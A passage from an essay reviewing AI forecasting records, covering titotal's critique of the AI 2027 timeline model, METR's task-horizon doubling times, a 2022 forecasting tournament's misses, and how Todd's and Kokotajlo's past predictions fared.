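On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. titotal points out that even an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The result depends heavily on the 10%, but the original model treated that number as certain. With 5% instead, the limit would be seven and a half years.

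Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed to correct several of them and conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought doublings in task length might get easier as tasks get longer, since an AI that can do a 100-year project may need few new skills for a 1,000-year one. They also argued that an imperfect model was better than none. An updated version had median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave a 25–40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

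Other readers valued the critique but disagreed about what followed from it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees that many of the flaws exist but argues that such models can still be useful.

The evidence since then is mixed. METR found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, which titotal warned might be a temporary burst. The pace has lasted, as METR's figure in November 2026 was 3.6 months, but there is little sign yet that each doubling takes less time than the last.

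Fixing the model would not have changed the story much. Lifland says the timing forecasts came fairly late in the project and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The dates in *AI 2027* therefore depend mostly on its authors' judgment, so their record as forecasters matters more than their code.

### Reluctance to believe in large changes

People also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a change because they have never seen anything like it. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the mathematics olympiad gold it achieved in 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. On this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with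 24.6% for experts.

Forecasts about research mathematics were even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI produced a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes for many of his low forecasts. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard benchmarks, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

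In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Collier and Kokotajlo debate the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo thinks people often apply it to claims they merely dislike, and that economists who followed it 200 years ago would not have believed in anything that has happened since. Collier answers that at almost any moment in history, it was correct to predict that you would not live through an industrial revolution. The rule is right most of the time but fails when a revolution is coming.

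The experiments on imagination suggest one reason for the reluctance. If picturing an event makes it seem more likely, an event that nobody has pictured may seem less likely than it is. The forecasters in Istanbul who saw only the diplomatic break may have underestimated its probability because they couldn't think of a cause. A scenario can correct that mistake, but it can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Kokotajlo says that writing a story sometimes convinces him that each step of something he had dismissed makes sense, and sometimes leaves him with plot holes he can't fix.

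### What the records test

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with an earlier survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. A forecaster could therefore build a good record on AI by extending the trend, without any insight into what happens when it stops holding.

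Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is more impressive because it predicted new kinds of AI system. Before ChatGPT existed, it described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of agents that check one another's work. It also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though it dated them two years too late. Collier called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". But people discuss this scenario now because it did well, and few will go back to the 2021 scenarios that failed.

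The biggest mistakes in Kokotajlo's scenario were about society. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and thought liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology by 2026. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and the chip shortage to ease, but the shortage got worse.

The tournament's forecasters were also too optimistic about physical technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. These examples are few, but they fit the diffusion-first view that building things takes longer than people expect, even when software improves faster. Kokotajlo rejects that lesson because he says he underestimated how far AI would spread. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, and there are now billions.

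Revenue has also grown faster than expected. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at around $65 billion. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had no extra growth from AI in 2026.

These records therefore test forecasts of AI's capabilities far more than forecasts of its effects on society, and they hardly test forecasts of whether people will lose control of it. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk, so predicting benchmarks well doesn't show whose fears are justified. The next questions will be settled in 2030, and a few are about the economy, including how many people in rich countries are still in the labour force.
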